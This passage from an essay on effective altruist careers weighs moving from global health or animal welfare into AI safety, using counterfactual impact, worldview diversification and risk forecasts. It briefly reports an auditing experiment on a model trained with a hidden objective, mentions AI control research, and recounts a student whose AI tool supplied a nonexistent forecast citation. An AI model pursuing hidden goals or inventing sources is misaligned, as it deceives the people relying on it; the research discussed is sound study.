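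Growing need is a stronger argument for giving money than for staying in a job. GiveWell raised $616 million in its 2025 year, far more than it gave out, partly because it aims to start each year with enough to cover that year's grants. It expects to give away about $1 billion in 2026. Finding programmes worth that much money and running them well takes capable people, which is a reason for them to stay. But returns diminish here too. In 2025 GiveWell generally considered grants that did at least 8 times as much good per dollar as its benchmark, and its average grant did 16 times as much. If the next dollar goes to a programme that only just qualifies, it does about half as much good as the average one.

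The cuts also put many experienced health workers out of a job, so the malaria manager's employer might now find a successor who would prevent 48 deaths a year instead of 40. Her staying would then save 2 lives a year, not 10. If the employer has no money to replace her, or if the nets reach the villages only because she knows the district officers, her staying could save far more than 10. She can learn more by asking who would replace her than from any estimate of the total need.

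### Whether AI safety work has reduced the risk

The sceptic who answered Dylan Matthews accepted that the AI safety community had been right about how fast AI would advance, but saw no strong evidence that it had made AI less dangerous. Films such as *The Terminator* had already spread the idea of dangerous machines, and the Pope and the United Nations might have spoken up about AI anyway once the technology improved. The sceptic admitted to knowing little about the field, but could not name a breakthrough by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in its 25 years or by Redwood Research in its five. Companies also have their own reasons to make AI reliable and understand how it works, since customers do not want a product that nobody can explain. On this view, effective altruists would have done more good by sticking to malaria nets, cage-free campaigns and earning to give.

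Some of those who replied defended the research itself. They cited an experiment in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only put questions to the model, failed. The sceptic suspected that the winners had just searched the training data for the answer. One team did succeed that way without access to a tool for picking out concepts inside the model, but the teams that were free to use the tool did use it. The sceptic also found the set-up artificial and compared it to killing cancer cells in a dish. That seems a fair description of the evidence, which shows that the tools can work in a test that researchers designed, where a simpler method also worked.

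Another defender tried to test whether companies would have done the work anyway. If commercial motives were enough, the leading AI companies should all study the inner workings of their models to a similar degree. But in a quick count of citations, which the defender called a crude search, Anthropic and Google DeepMind appeared to do more of this research than OpenAI, and OpenAI much more than the rest. That order roughly matches how seriously outsiders think each company takes safety. This is some evidence that people's concern about safety, and not only customer demand, determines how much of this research gets done, but it doesn't show whether the research has lowered the risk.

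Others listed what effective altruists had helped to build. Governments have more and better-staffed AI safety institutes, independent evaluators such as METR test AI systems, and training programmes such as MATS and BlueDot have brought many people into the field. Many of those who built these organisations took lower pay or less glamorous work to do it. Some of this would have happened without them, but later. A critic pointed out that these were all steps towards safety, while the sceptic had asked about safety itself. The defender answered that AI had not yet been capable of causing a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one. That answer is reasonable, but it means that people who move into AI safety have to take its central benefit largely on trust.

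The defender's best example was AI control, which Redwood Research pioneered. Researchers in this area assume that a model may have bad goals and look for ways to stop it doing serious damage anyway. A company has some commercial reason to do this work, but the defender suspected that without Redwood the work would have come noticeably later.

A more serious charge is that people worried about AI made it more dangerous. One commenter who otherwise thought well of AI safety work suggested that its early advocates had got future leaders of the industry obsessed with powerful AI, introduced DeepMind's founders to one another and helped OpenAI get started. If so, they may have started the race between companies earlier and sped it up. Safety research raises a similar worry. Training models on people's ratings of their answers made AI easier to steer, but also much easier to sell. Paul Christiano,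 a prominent safety researcher, has written about the technique's effects.

The commenter had not looked closely at the history and did not claim to know whether the harm outweighed the good. Even if the harm was greater, the race is already under way, so someone who takes a safety job in 2026 would not be starting it. They could still speed it up, particularly if their work makes a company's products more useful.

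In the campaigner's example, a typical campaigner produced 10 units of good a year and a typical AI safety researcher produced 30. Campaigning comes out ahead if companies would have done more than two-thirds of the researcher's work anyway, or if the research has more than a one-in-three chance of backfiring and doing 30 units of harm. Both possibilities are plausible for some jobs. But for either doubt to favor campaigning, a person who thinks AI safety does a hundred times as much good would need to believe that companies would have done over 99% of the work anyway, or that the research was almost as likely to do harm as good.

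The sceptic's question, whether the work would be done anyway, is therefore most useful when asked about a particular job. A company that sells AI has strong reasons to pay for research that makes its models more reliable, whoever applies for the post. It has less reason to pay outsiders to look for dangers that might delay a launch, or to help legislators write rules that bind it. An animal campaigner's skills are better suited to this second kind of work, so the objection applies less to them than to a programmer who would join an AI company.

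One reply to Matthews argued the other way, pointing to the money that Anthropic's co-founders may give away. Most of them had been close to effective altruism, and they have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The commenter estimated that this could come to nearly $38 billion, almost ten times what Coefficient Giving has ever disbursed, and a good part of it might go to health and animals. Nobody can count on this money, because it depends on Anthropic's share price. If it does arrive, charities will need many more people who know how to spend it well, and those who stayed in health and animal work will be the obvious candidates.

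### Caring about those who suffer now

Some people would stay even if they accepted every factual claim in the case for AI safety. Benjamin Todd's argument relies heavily on a million future generations who would never live if civilisation ended. On one common moral view, an outcome can only be bad if it is bad for somebody, so those generations get no weight, because people who never exist can't be worse off. Others believe that the worst off should be helped first, or that relieving suffering matters more than adding happiness.

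The doctor in Uganda traces his choice partly to hearing in church, at sixteen, that anyone with two shirts should share with the person who has none. He thinks most people can find somewhere to do a decent amount of good, "not always the most good possible, but good enough."

Such people disagree with Todd about whose interests count and how much. Anyone calculating an expected value has to settle that first, so the disagreement is not a mistake in arithmetic. A larger estimate of the number of future people will not move someone who gives those people no weight. It might be reasonable to challenge their moral view, and someone unsure which view is right also has to decide how to act under that uncertainty, but better calculations would not settle either question.

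The best reply is to count only the eight billion people alive now, whom the same disaster would kill. Cutting the chance of that by one in a million would save 8,000 of them in expectation, as many as $40 million would save if given to GiveWell's charities at $5,000 a life. So even if the malaria manager cared only about people who already exist, she would have a reason to move if she thought one career could reduce the risk by that much, though nobody has shown that it could. The reply is less persuasive for the animal campaigner, because saving humanity would not by itself free any hens from cages.

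In 2022, effective altruists argued on their online forum about whether to tell students that it is fine not to go into AI. One participant thought that people should have a reason for passing over each of the ten or so best things they could do, and that AI safety was on that list for many people. The participant also thought that anyone who found the arguments about AI unconvincing should write down why, because if they were right, the movement should shift billions of dollars elsewhere. Still, the participant accepted that many people should not work on AI safety, such as those who could make 400 times as much progress on a problem 400 times smaller.

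Another participant objected to treating any one cause as the default. Plenty of people think a different cause is most important, and nobody expects everyone who doubts the movement's approach to global health to write an essay about it. The participant preferred to assume that people had thought about their choices, and recalled meeting a dentist who had excellent reasons for choosing dentistry. Another worry was that newcomers at conferences had sat through one short meeting after another in which strangers hinted that they were probably doing something wrong with their careers. Many found this exhausting and lost interest in the movement.

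The first participant replied that a typical member could probably find something at least 10% better to do after an hour with a very good adviser. The objector mostly agreed, but thought such questions belonged in a long conversation about someone's work, not in a few minutes with a stranger. These are good reasons not to press students to go into AI, but they give a student little reason to avoid the field. If the twenty-year-old mathematician has no strong moral view that favours the people and animals alive today, she should probably ask a very good adviser for an hour's conversation.

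## The case for spreading people across causes

A community of several thousand people has to decide how many of them should work on each cause, a question that no individual member faces. AI safety could be the most pressing problem in the world without being the right place for all of them, just as a town that badly needs a doctor doesn't need every resident to study medicine. Some effective altruists therefore want the community to deliberately keep people in several causes, and much of their reasoning comes from a foundation that had to decide how to divide its money among causes.

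### Worldview diversification

Worldview diversification means dividing resources, not necessarily equally, among several worldviews instead of backing only the best guess. A worldview here is a set of debatable assumptions about what matters, how change happens and which evidence to trust. The idea dates from 2016, when Coefficient Giving, the large funder that now employs Dylan Matthews, was called Open Philanthropy. The current version is the funder's *Worldview Diversification*. Coefficient Giving works with four worldviews, which respectively prioritize measurable gains in human wellbeing, the prevention of unlikely but enormous catastrophes, scientific and technological progress, and the interests of animals as well as people.

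Coefficient Giving has several responses to the case for concentrating on one cause, though they don't all support the same conclusion. It takes that case seriously. The argument is that an investor who knew which stock would do best would buy nothing else, and donors have even less reason to hedge, because a donor whose projects all fail does not go bankrupt. Someone who wants to do the most good therefore seems to have reason to accept a high risk of achieving nothing in return for a larger expected value.

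One reason is that returns diminish. In 2016 the funder guessed that in fields such as farm animal welfare or AI risk, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose it can choose among ten worldviews, and the best does five times as much good as each of the others for the same money. If a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good in the best and 1 unit in each of the other nine, an equal split does 14 units. Putting everything into the best only doubles its 5 units, to 10. An equal split can therefore do more good even if the funder has no doubts about its values, but the worldviews have to be fairly close in how much good they do for the same money. If the best did a hundred times as much good as each of the others, putting everything into it would do 200 units and an equal split only 109.

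Another argument is that nobody knows how to compare some values. Coefficient Giving estimated in 2016 that a dollar spent persuading companies to give up cages did about 10,000 times as much good as a dollar given to a leading malaria charity, if a year of a hen's life counts as much as a year of a person's. If hens don't count, the dollar spent on cages did no good. On these figures, a 1% chance that hens count equally would make the campaigns a hundred times better in expectation, and almost all the money would go to them. Coefficient Giving doubts that every moral view can be measured on the single scale this calculation requires, so it divides its money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall. It considers this doubt its most compelling argument for dividing the money, though it grants that the philosophy is controversial and that the resulting split will not do the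 most good by any one standard.

The 2016 version added a thought experiment in which people with different values meet before any of them knows who will be rich. They might agree that whoever gets most of the money will support the others' favourite causes too. If ten times the money does twice the good, a rich person who gives nine-tenths of it to their causes loses only half of what she could have achieved by her own values, while the others gain a great deal by theirs. This argument about fairness between people who disagree gives a community that includes the animal campaigner a reason to support his work, though it gives him no reason to doubt his own values.

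Spreading across causes also preserves option value, the benefit of being able to change course later. A funder that already has staff and contacts in a field can expand there quickly if its views change, and Coefficient Giving says its views have changed a good deal over the past decade. Working in several fields also lets a funder apply lessons from one to another, for example from global health to pandemic prevention. Backing many long shots can also help a funder judge its own reasoning, because ten failures out of ten are some evidence that the reasoning was bad, while a single failure could be bad luck.

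None of this means an individual should divide her efforts. In 2016 the funder did not think diversification made sense for someone giving $100 a year, or even $100,000. In the current version, it accepts that smaller donors, and people with more conviction about one worldview, may reasonably concentrate on a single area. The malaria manager is like a small donor, because one career is far too little to exhaust the opportunities in any cause. How the community divides its people matters to her because it determines which causes are short of people.

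### How large a share the best cause should get

In a simple model, every doubling of the people in a cause adds the same amount of good, as in the parasite example. Returns are then logarithmic, so the value of one more person is inversely proportional to the number already there. The model has ten causes, and if each had the same number of people, one more person in the best cause would do five times as much good as one more in any other.

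If *n* people work on an ordinary cause, the next person there adds 1/*n* units of good. In the best cause, the next person adds 5/*n*. A community has divided its people well when the next person would add the same amount of good in every cause, because otherwise somebody could do more good by moving. That happens when the best cause has five times as many people as each of the others. In a community of 1,400, the best cause would have 500 people, or about 36%, and each of the other nine would have 100.

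The share rises with the advantage of the best cause:

| Advantage of the best cause over each of the other nine | Its best share |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 18% |
| 5 times | 36% |
| 20 times | 69% |
| 100 times | 92% |
| 1,000 times | 99% |

So people who accept a thousandfold advantage for AI, as 80,000 Hours' scores implied in 2016, have almost no reason on these grounds to spread out. The best share also depends on how quickly returns diminish. If ten times the resources always do twice the good, as the funder guessed, the best share for a cause with a fivefold advantage is 10/19, or 53%. Nobody has measured how quickly returns diminish in AI safety, so a community can use the model to learn which facts would change the answer, but can't treat 36% as a target.

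The answer depends most on how many people the favoured cause has now. If only 200 of the 1,400 work on it and the rest are spread evenly across the other causes, each ordinary cause has about 133. The next person adds 0.025 units in the favoured cause and 0.0075 in an ordinary one, so somebody who moves does more than three times as much good. If 700 already work on the favoured cause, the next person does almost twice as much good in an ordinary one. Diminishing returns are therefore a reason to stay in an ordinary cause only once the favoured cause has enough people that the next person would do more good elsewhere. Even if every cause needs some people, a particular cause may already have enough.

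The calculation should also include everyone who works on a cause, including people outside the community. Suppose the 1,400 members have divided themselves in a way that would be ideal if nobody else worked on these causes, but 9,900 outsiders also work on one of the ordinary causes. The next person there adds one ten-thousandth of a unit, while the next person in the best cause adds one hundredth. Each of the 100 members in the crowded cause could therefore do about a hundred times as much good by moving to the best cause.

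Outsiders crowd a cause only if they take opportunities that the community would have taken, so global health may be less like that crowded cause than its far larger workforce suggests. A hospital administrator in Paris doesn't make it less useful to deliver nets in northern Nigeria, and GiveWell still finds cheap programmes that nobody else has funded. The malaria manager should count the people and money that could reach her villages, and there may be very little of either.

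Those numbers are also changing. If health aid falls by 29 to 46%, as the OECD projects, the next dollar becomes about 40 to 85% more valuable under the logarithmic model. If the AI safety workforce grows by 25% a year, it doubles in about three years, which halves the value of adding one more person. Both trends favour staying in health, but they are far too small to cancel a hundredfold difference. Stronger evidence that AI is dangerous or imminent could also outweigh them.

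### Where people and money go now

Effective altruists do not agree on one best cause. The latest survey of the movement, from 2024, drew about 1,850 responses. Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that around 70% of respondents rated AI risks as a top or near-top priority, and about as many said the same of global health and poverty. AI was slightly more likely to be a respondent's single top cause. Only AI and animal welfare have risen steadily in priority since the surveys began asking about them.

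| | Share wanted by all respondents | Share wanted by highly engaged respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term causes, including AI | 35.0% | 38.9% |
| People alive now | 36.6% | 29.6% |
| Animals alive now | 24.3% | 26.1% |

Respondents also wanted 10.0% for other causes, but the published averages for the whole group add up to about 106%, so the figures are only approximate. The figures also describe what members want rather than where they work. Still, even the most engaged respondents would give more than half of the movement's resources to people and animals alive now. These respondents rate AI more highly than less engaged members do, perhaps because people come to favour AI as they learn more, or because those who don't favour it leave.

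Coefficient Giving also spreads its money across causes. It directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than 50% above the year before (Berger, *2025 Letter from the CEO*, 2026). Over $400 million of that went to improving the lives of people and farm animals (Coefficient Giving, *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025*, 2026). That leaves up to about $600 million for everything else it supports, including AI safety.

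In 2026 the balance of funding shifted sharply towards health. Coefficient Giving had promised GiveWell $175 million for the year, then raised this to $1 billion, about as much as it gave to all causes in 2025. It calls the increase a one-off surge to prepare charities for the much larger sums it expects for this kind of work in future. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that, with more money coming in, GiveWell lowered its standard for grants from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times. GiveWell estimates that this may add around $90 million in grants this year. A dollar given to a programme at the new threshold does a quarter less good than one at the old threshold, so returns diminish, but modestly for such a large increase in funding.

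Far more money may come from Anthropic, which went public in November 2026. At the IPO price, the founders' pledge was worth $112 billion, about three times the earlier estimate, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. By comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion since 2014.

Anthropic's staff may add to this. About half of them take part in a scheme that matches the shares they pledge to charity, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. The company is also putting 5% of its shares into a fund for the public good. Together with the founders' pledge, these commitments cover roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares, The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* reports. But many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders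 can also withdraw their pledges, and the share price fell below the offer price within days, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. The company's fund may spend heavily on workers who lose their jobs to AI, a cause outside global health, animal welfare and AI safety.

Nobody knows how the donors will divide the rest. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* predicts that much of it will go to AI safety organisations and to political candidates who favour AI regulation, with some reaching health charities through GiveWell and Coefficient Giving. Whichever cause receives the money will need people who can spend it well. GiveWell has increased its research staff from 38 to 79 in two years and is still hiring. Its malaria team expects to direct nearly three times as much money in 2026 as in 2025. If donations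 to health grow that fast, experienced malaria managers could become scarcer than money for nets. The same could happen in AI safety, which already seems to lack people more than ideas. The prospect of so much money weakens the case for earning to give in both causes.

### The portfolio approach

80,000 Hours applied similar reasoning to careers before it narrowed its work to AI. Its *Doing good together* contrasts two ways of choosing. In the "single-player" approach, a person treats everyone else's choices as fixed and looks for the best opportunity left over. In the portfolio approach, she imagines the community as a single agent. She lists the opportunities that are good enough for the community to take, works out how it would ideally divide its people among them, and then does whatever moves the community closest to that division.

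80,000 Hours' rough guess is that, if everyone agreed on which causes came first, the ideal division would be 40% of people in the most effective area, 23% in the next one or two, 15% in neglected areas that might later prove to be the best, 12% in research on which problems matter most, and 10% in areas with a high probability of success. It warns that any of these numbers could easily be off by 10 points or more. Disagreement about priorities would spread people even more widely.

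Diminishing returns explain part of this spread, and the value of information explains another part. When one person discovers an important new problem, the whole community can act on it, so information is worth more to a group than to someone working alone. 80,000 Hours suggests that a community should invest 5 to 30% of its resources in exploring, which would mean 150 to 900 people in a community of 3,000 dedicated members. But it adds that this is no reason to put more effort into well-understood work, such as handing out malaria nets. The malaria manager would therefore not help the community explore by staying in her job.

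Someone who stays in global health or animal welfare can also help her community by improving its reputation. 80,000 Hours thinks global health and factory farming are perhaps the best places to find successes that outsiders can recognise. It also recommends compromise. Suppose a member values one option at 11 units and another at 10, while the other members value the first at 10 and the second at 30. She should usually take the second, because the others may know something she doesn't and will be more willing to help her later. This advice applies only where she gives up little by her own standards. It doesn't justify continuing to campaign for hens if she thinks AI safety does a hundred times as much good.

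80,000 Hours could follow this approach and still devote itself to AI, as long as others advised people in the remaining causes. The article says it would welcome other providers of career advice. Its critics in 2025 doubted that existing providers were big enough to replace it.

### Who should stay and who should move

Even if a community knew how many people each cause needed, it would still have to decide which people should work on each. In the earlier example, the animal campaigner would do more good by campaigning for AI legislation than for hens, so he should move. Now suppose a recent graduate is applying for the same jobs, and each organisation can hire only one person.

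| | Units of good on AI legislation | Units of good on cage-free eggs |
|---|---|---|
| Animal campaigner | 30 | 20 |
| Recent graduate | 25 | 5 |

The campaigner and the graduate produce 45 units if he stays and she takes the AI job, but only 35 if he takes the AI job and she replaces him. He should therefore stay, even though he would do more good on AI than he does on eggs, and more than she would on AI. She would do little good in his job because she lacks his years of experience with supermarkets.

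Calculating his counterfactual impact gives the same result. By moving, he adds 5 units to the AI work, because he is slightly better than the graduate, and he frees her to produce 5 units for hens. But he gives up 20, so the total falls by 10. 80,000 Hours thinks people often forget that taking a job frees the person who would otherwise have done it to do something else, and so they say there's no point in taking a job that somebody else would do almost as well. If the graduate's alternative were a job worth 20 units instead of 5, the campaigner should move, since the gains would be 25 and the loss 20.

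He should also move if the AI organisation can hire them both, even though that would leave nobody to campaign for hens, because together they would produce 55 units there. As with Carlie and Dave, comparative advantage matters only when places are limited. 80,000 Hours used the idea in its early days, when Benjamin Todd and his colleague Matt each considered either running the organisation or taking a well-paid job to fund it. They concluded that Todd would run it better and Matt could earn more, so they divided the roles that way.

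Thousands of strangers can't compare themselves in this way as two friends can, but each can ask a hiring manager how large a donation would be as useful to the organisation as their work, and how good the next candidate is. The answers are rough, and a manager who likes the applicant may exaggerate. But the campaigner would learn a good deal from hearing that the next-best applicant for the AI job was almost as good as he was, and that nobody with his experience had applied to replace him.

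### Why a group can learn more when its members disagree

The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher studied a similar question in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), which asks how scientists should divide themselves between rival methods of solving a problem. Suppose ten scientists can use either of two methods. The better one has a 60% chance of success if all ten use it and 50% if only five do. The other has a 30% chance if five use it. If the scientists split evenly and the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one method works is 65%, compared with 60% if everyone uses the better one.

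Scientists who each ask which method is more promising will all pick the same one. Kitcher argued that scientists who want credit may divide themselves among methods better than those who care only about the truth, because someone who wants a prize has a reason to join the smaller group, where she has fewer rivals. Effective altruists have no such prize for working on an unfashionable cause and may lose status in the movement for doing so, which makes them more likely to crowd into the same causes.

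The parallel is imperfect, because either method would solve the scientists' problem, whereas bed nets will not prevent an AI disaster if safety research fails. Kitcher's argument applies more directly within a single cause. A community worried about AI has good reason to back technical research, regulation and international agreements at once, since any of them might fail.

Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) is closer to the question of which cause is best. In his computer models, scientists choose between two options without knowing which is better. Each tries the one that looks better, then updates on her own results and those of the colleagues she hears from. When everyone hears from everyone, the group usually settles faster than a group with fewer links between members, but more often on the worse option. An unlucky run of early results can persuade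 them all to abandon the better option, and then nobody collects the evidence that would reveal the mistake. Groups with fewer links keep testing both options for longer.

Zollman's real-world example was stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 failed to find bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers gave up on the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. In the 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that they do.

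Stubborn members also helped in Zollman's models, because they kept testing an option after others had given up on it. But a group that was both stubborn and poorly connected disagreed for too long. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) later found that limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard, for instance because the options are nearly equal or there is little evidence.

Choosing among causes is hard in that sense, and effective altruists are closely connected. They read the same forum and go to the same conferences, and many depend on the same funder. Transformer describes a risk of groupthink in AI safety, where donors and the organisations that monitor AI companies may share a worldview. Coefficient Giving has itself asked for more funders to correct its blind spots. These are reasons to want some able people to doubt the consensus and keep testing alternatives.

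But the scientists in Zollman's models get results each time they try something, while people in AI safety rarely find out whether they have made a disaster less likely. Keeping people in animal welfare would teach the community about hens and companies, but very little about whether AI safety was the better choice. Learning also takes time, and if transformative AI arrives within five years, the community may not have the chance to use what it learns.

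### Gains from trade and the case for concentrating

Nuño Sempere, who researches how to estimate the value of projects, objects to giving each cause a fixed share of funding in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*. Suppose a funder gives the same amount to health and to animals every year. In the first year it finds excellent health projects and mediocre animal ones, so another $1 million for health would save 250 lives, while the last $1 million for animals frees a million hens. In the second year, the last $1 million for health saves only 150 lives, while another $1 million for animals would free three million hens.

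The funder could move $1 million from animals to health in the first year and move it back in the second. This would save 100 more lives and free two million more hens without changing the total budget for either cause. The change is better whether someone cares only about people, only about hens, or about both, so the funder doesn't need to decide how many hens are worth a human life.

Sempere considers two remedies. The funder could let its worldviews trade with each other, as parties in a parliament do, or it could estimate how much it values each outcome and spend so that the last dollar is worth the same in every cause and year. He suspects the second would be better for a funder, because bargains depend on things like the negotiators' skill. He concedes that nobody can yet make the estimates properly. The methods are fairly advanced for global health, new for animal welfare, and very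 rudimentary for the distant future. But he thinks better methods would cost less than $10 million, which is little for a foundation with tens of billions.

Sempere's objection is stronger against rigid shares than against diversification in general. In 2017 the funder had already said it should take an opportunity to do an unusually large amount of good by one worldview if this meant doing only modestly less good by another. Sempere finds this principle inelegant, but it still captures much of the gain. The sudden increase in money for GiveWell in 2026 also shows that the funder changes the shares when it sees a reason to.

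Careers allow fewer trades of this kind. The malaria manager can't work on AI in the years when it is most promising and return whenever malaria is, because she would lose her contacts each time. But two people can trade places. Suppose someone who cares most about hens has the right experience for AI policy, and someone who worries most about AI is very good at persuading supermarkets. If each works on the cause the other cares about, both causes gain. They have to trust each other to stay, which is hard over a whole career. The person who is good at persuading supermarkets could get part of the benefit by campaigning for hens and donating to AI safety.

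A more basic objection applies to anyone acting alone. Jack Malde's *Against philanthropic diversification* (2022) argues that small donors should give everything to the charity they think best, even if they think it only slightly better than the next. Their donations are too small to cause diminishing returns, so every dollar given to the second-best charity does less good in expectation. Splitting makes donors surer that they themselves have done some good, but whether that is a good reason to split depends on how they should regard risk. A commenter on Malde's article quoted a 1997 column in *Slate* with a similar argument. If a stranger gave $100 to your favourite charity today, you wouldn't respond by giving your own money elsewhere, so having given $100 yourself is no reason to give your next $100 elsewhere.

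Malde's argument is sound for a donor who can rank the charities on one scale. It becomes weaker when the donor is unsure which moral view is right and can't compare the views. Suppose one project does 4 units of good by one view and 1 unit of harm by another, and a second project does the reverse. A third, more cautious project does 1 unit of good by both views. Splitting the money equally between the first two does 1.5 units of good by both views, which is better than the cautious project. Malde replied that someone willing to put both views on one scale can still add up the totals and choose a single best project. The disagreement is therefore about whether such a scale exists.

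A community might also diversify to limit how badly it could go wrong. Say a person does between 0 and 30 units of good in one cause and between 0 and 10 in another, and nobody can say more than that. If everyone works on the first cause, the community could do up to 10 units less good per person than if everyone had worked on the second. If everyone works on the second, it could fall short by up to 30. With three-quarters of its people in the first and a quarter in the second, it can't fall short of the better choice by more than 7.5. This is a reason to spread out, but the best split depends entirely on the upper limits of 30 and 10, and people would have to invent those for AI safety.

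Malde's argument also depends on other donors not reasoning the same way at the same time. David Manheim pointed out in a comment that it can fail when many people use the same method to choose, the best charity can use only a limited amount of money, and nobody coordinates. Donors who each give too little to fill the charity's funding gap then overfill it together. Career changers who follow the same adviser face this problem too. The malaria manager should consider where people are heading as well as where they work now, because an organisation that is short of staff this month might have hundreds of new applicants by the time she has retrained.

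## What the expected value estimates show

Both the malaria manager's decision and the share of people a community should put into AI safety depend on how much more good one person does in AI safety than elsewhere. When 80,000 Hours scored AI a thousand times ahead of health in 2016, it was comparing whole causes. A few people have since tried to value a single career, usually in GiveWell-equivalent dollars, meaning the amount someone would have to donate to GiveWell's top charities to do the same good. Their arithmetic is easy to check, but their inputs are harder to assess because some are careful estimates and others are guesses.

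### Turning a career into dollars

The calculation multiplies six numbers:

1. the probability of an AI catastrophe
2. the share of that risk which disappears each time the total effort on safety research doubles
3. the part of a doubling that one person contributes
4. the chance that nobody equally good would have filled the job
5. the number of people at stake
6. the cost of saving a life through GiveWell's charities

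The first five give the number of lives the career saves in expectation. Multiplying that number by the sixth gives the donation that would save as many lives.

A first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania did this calculation in 2026 to choose between AI safety and founding a company to fund donations. The student tried to pick inputs a sceptic could accept, but several are guesses and one turned out to be a mistake. The inputs therefore work well as an illustration, but not as evidence of what a career is worth.

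| Input | Student's figure | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 0.75% | |
| Relative reduction per doubling | 5% | A doubling cuts the risk by 1 in 2,700 |
| Part of a doubling | 0.000164 | The person cuts it by 1 in 16 million |
| Chance that nobody equal would have filled the job | 30% | 1 in 54 million |
| People at stake | 90 billion | 1,660 lives |
| Cost per life | $5,400 | $8.9 million |

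The third input is how much of a doubling the student's career would add to the field's total research. The student expected to graduate in 2029 and assumed that AGI would end the career about 3.6 years later. Using data on Norwegian academics, the student supposed that a new researcher produces 30% as much as the average one for two years and 70% after that, so the career would equal 1.7 years of an average researcher's work. The whole field would have done about 15,000 such years by then. If every doubling has the same effect, the student would add log₂(1 + 1.7/15,000), or 0.000164, of a doubling.

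Most of the 90 billion people have not been born yet. The student assumed 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% chance in each generation that something other than AI ends humanity. Dividing 3.3 billion by 0.02 gives 165 billion future people. The student halved that because humanity might recover from an AI catastrophe, then added the eight billion people alive now to get about 90 billion. The student also raised the cost per life saved from $4,000 to $5,400, because powerful AI might make a donation redundant or kill the people the donation had saved.

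The student published a total of $13.6 million, compared with the $8.9 million given here. The published total seems to use the lower price of $4,000 a life. At that price, the inputs in the table give only $6.6 million, about half of what the student reported, and nothing in the published explanation accounts for the difference.

The mistake in the first input matters far more. The student had credited the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record. In May 2026 a member of the group pointed out that its 2022 figure was 25%, and that a January 2026 AGI forecast the student had also cited did not exist. The student had used an AI model to find sources, had probably not checked this one, and could not say where the 0.75% came from. The student now endorses the estimate only to show what sceptical assumptions imply. With 25% in the first row, the same formula gives about 55,000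 lives, or $298 million.

### Counting only people alive now

Someone who gives no weight to people who may never exist can replace the 90 billion with 8 billion. The student's career then saves about 147 lives, worth $0.8 million over the 3.6 years, or $220,000 a year. Few graduates could donate that much, but changing this one input has cut the estimate by a factor of eleven.

People can reject AI safety without holding extreme beliefs, although the student argued that they would need several sceptical beliefs at once, which would be overconfident. Suppose somebody counts only people alive now and puts the risk at 0.38%, a figure that some of the best forecasters have given. The career then saves 75 lives. If a doubling of research removes 1% of the risk instead of 5%, it saves 15. If the chance that nobody equal would have filled the job is also lower, at 10% instead of 30%, it saves 5.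 That is worth $27,000, or about $7,500 a year, which many graduates could donate. Someone who accepts a 25% risk and a 10% reduction per doubling gets about 9,800 lives. The two estimates differ by a factor of almost 2,000, even though both count only people alive now.

The same calculation works for the malaria manager. If her experience makes her 80% as productive as the average person in AI safety, she would add 2.9 years of research over the same period. With the student's other inputs and counting only people alive now, she would save about 250 lives by moving. If she stays, she would save 36, assuming she prevents 50 deaths a year and her replacement would prevent 40. Moving would then save about seven times as many lives, and it would remain the better choice until the reduction per doubling falls to about 0.7%.

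If nobody would replace her, staying saves 180 lives, and the two options are close. At a risk of 0.38%, moving would save only about 125 lives, so staying would be better. Her ranking of the two jobs can therefore change with whether she would be replaced, which she could ask her employer, or with the size of the risk, which nobody can look up.

### What experts think the risk is

The most recent large set of forecasts is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), based on a survey in May and June. The institute asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within a five-year period. If AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance of this by 2100 at 2%. If by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks, the figure is 10%. In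 that rapid scenario, the same experts put the chance of a catastrophe that large from any cause at 15%, and the median expert attributes about two-thirds of that risk to AI.

These forecasts can't go straight into the formula, which is for extinction, because they include disasters that kill only a tenth of humanity. Expected deaths are easier to compare. A 10% chance of losing at least 800 million people means at least 80 million expected deaths, and the student's 0.75% chance of losing all eight billion means 60 million. So if only people alive now count, the figure the student got by mistake is close to what experts expect in the rapid scenario.

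Estimates from other groups vary widely. In a forecasting tournament published in 2023, 89 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting real events, debated the question with 80 experts. The superforecasters ended at a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the experts at 3%. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%. That figure is now three years old. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the survey's leader in October 2025, mentions a further round in 2024 whose results had not yet been published. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to bring together 22 people with opposing views. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

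The table shows what each forecast would mean for the student's career if we count only people alive now. For simplicity, it assumes an existential catastrophe would kill everybody.

| Forecast for 2100 | Risk | Expected deaths | Lives saved by the career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics in the collaboration | 0.12% | 10 million | 24 |
| 2026 experts, slow progress | 2% | at least 16 million | at least 39 |
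| Superforecasters in the tournament | 0.38% | 30 million | 75 |
| 2026 experts, rapid progress | 10% | at least 80 million | at least 196 |
| Experts in the tournament | 3% | 240 million | 590 |
| AI researchers in 2023 | 5% | 400 million | 980 |
| Worried group in the collaboration | 20% | 1.6 billion | 3,900 |

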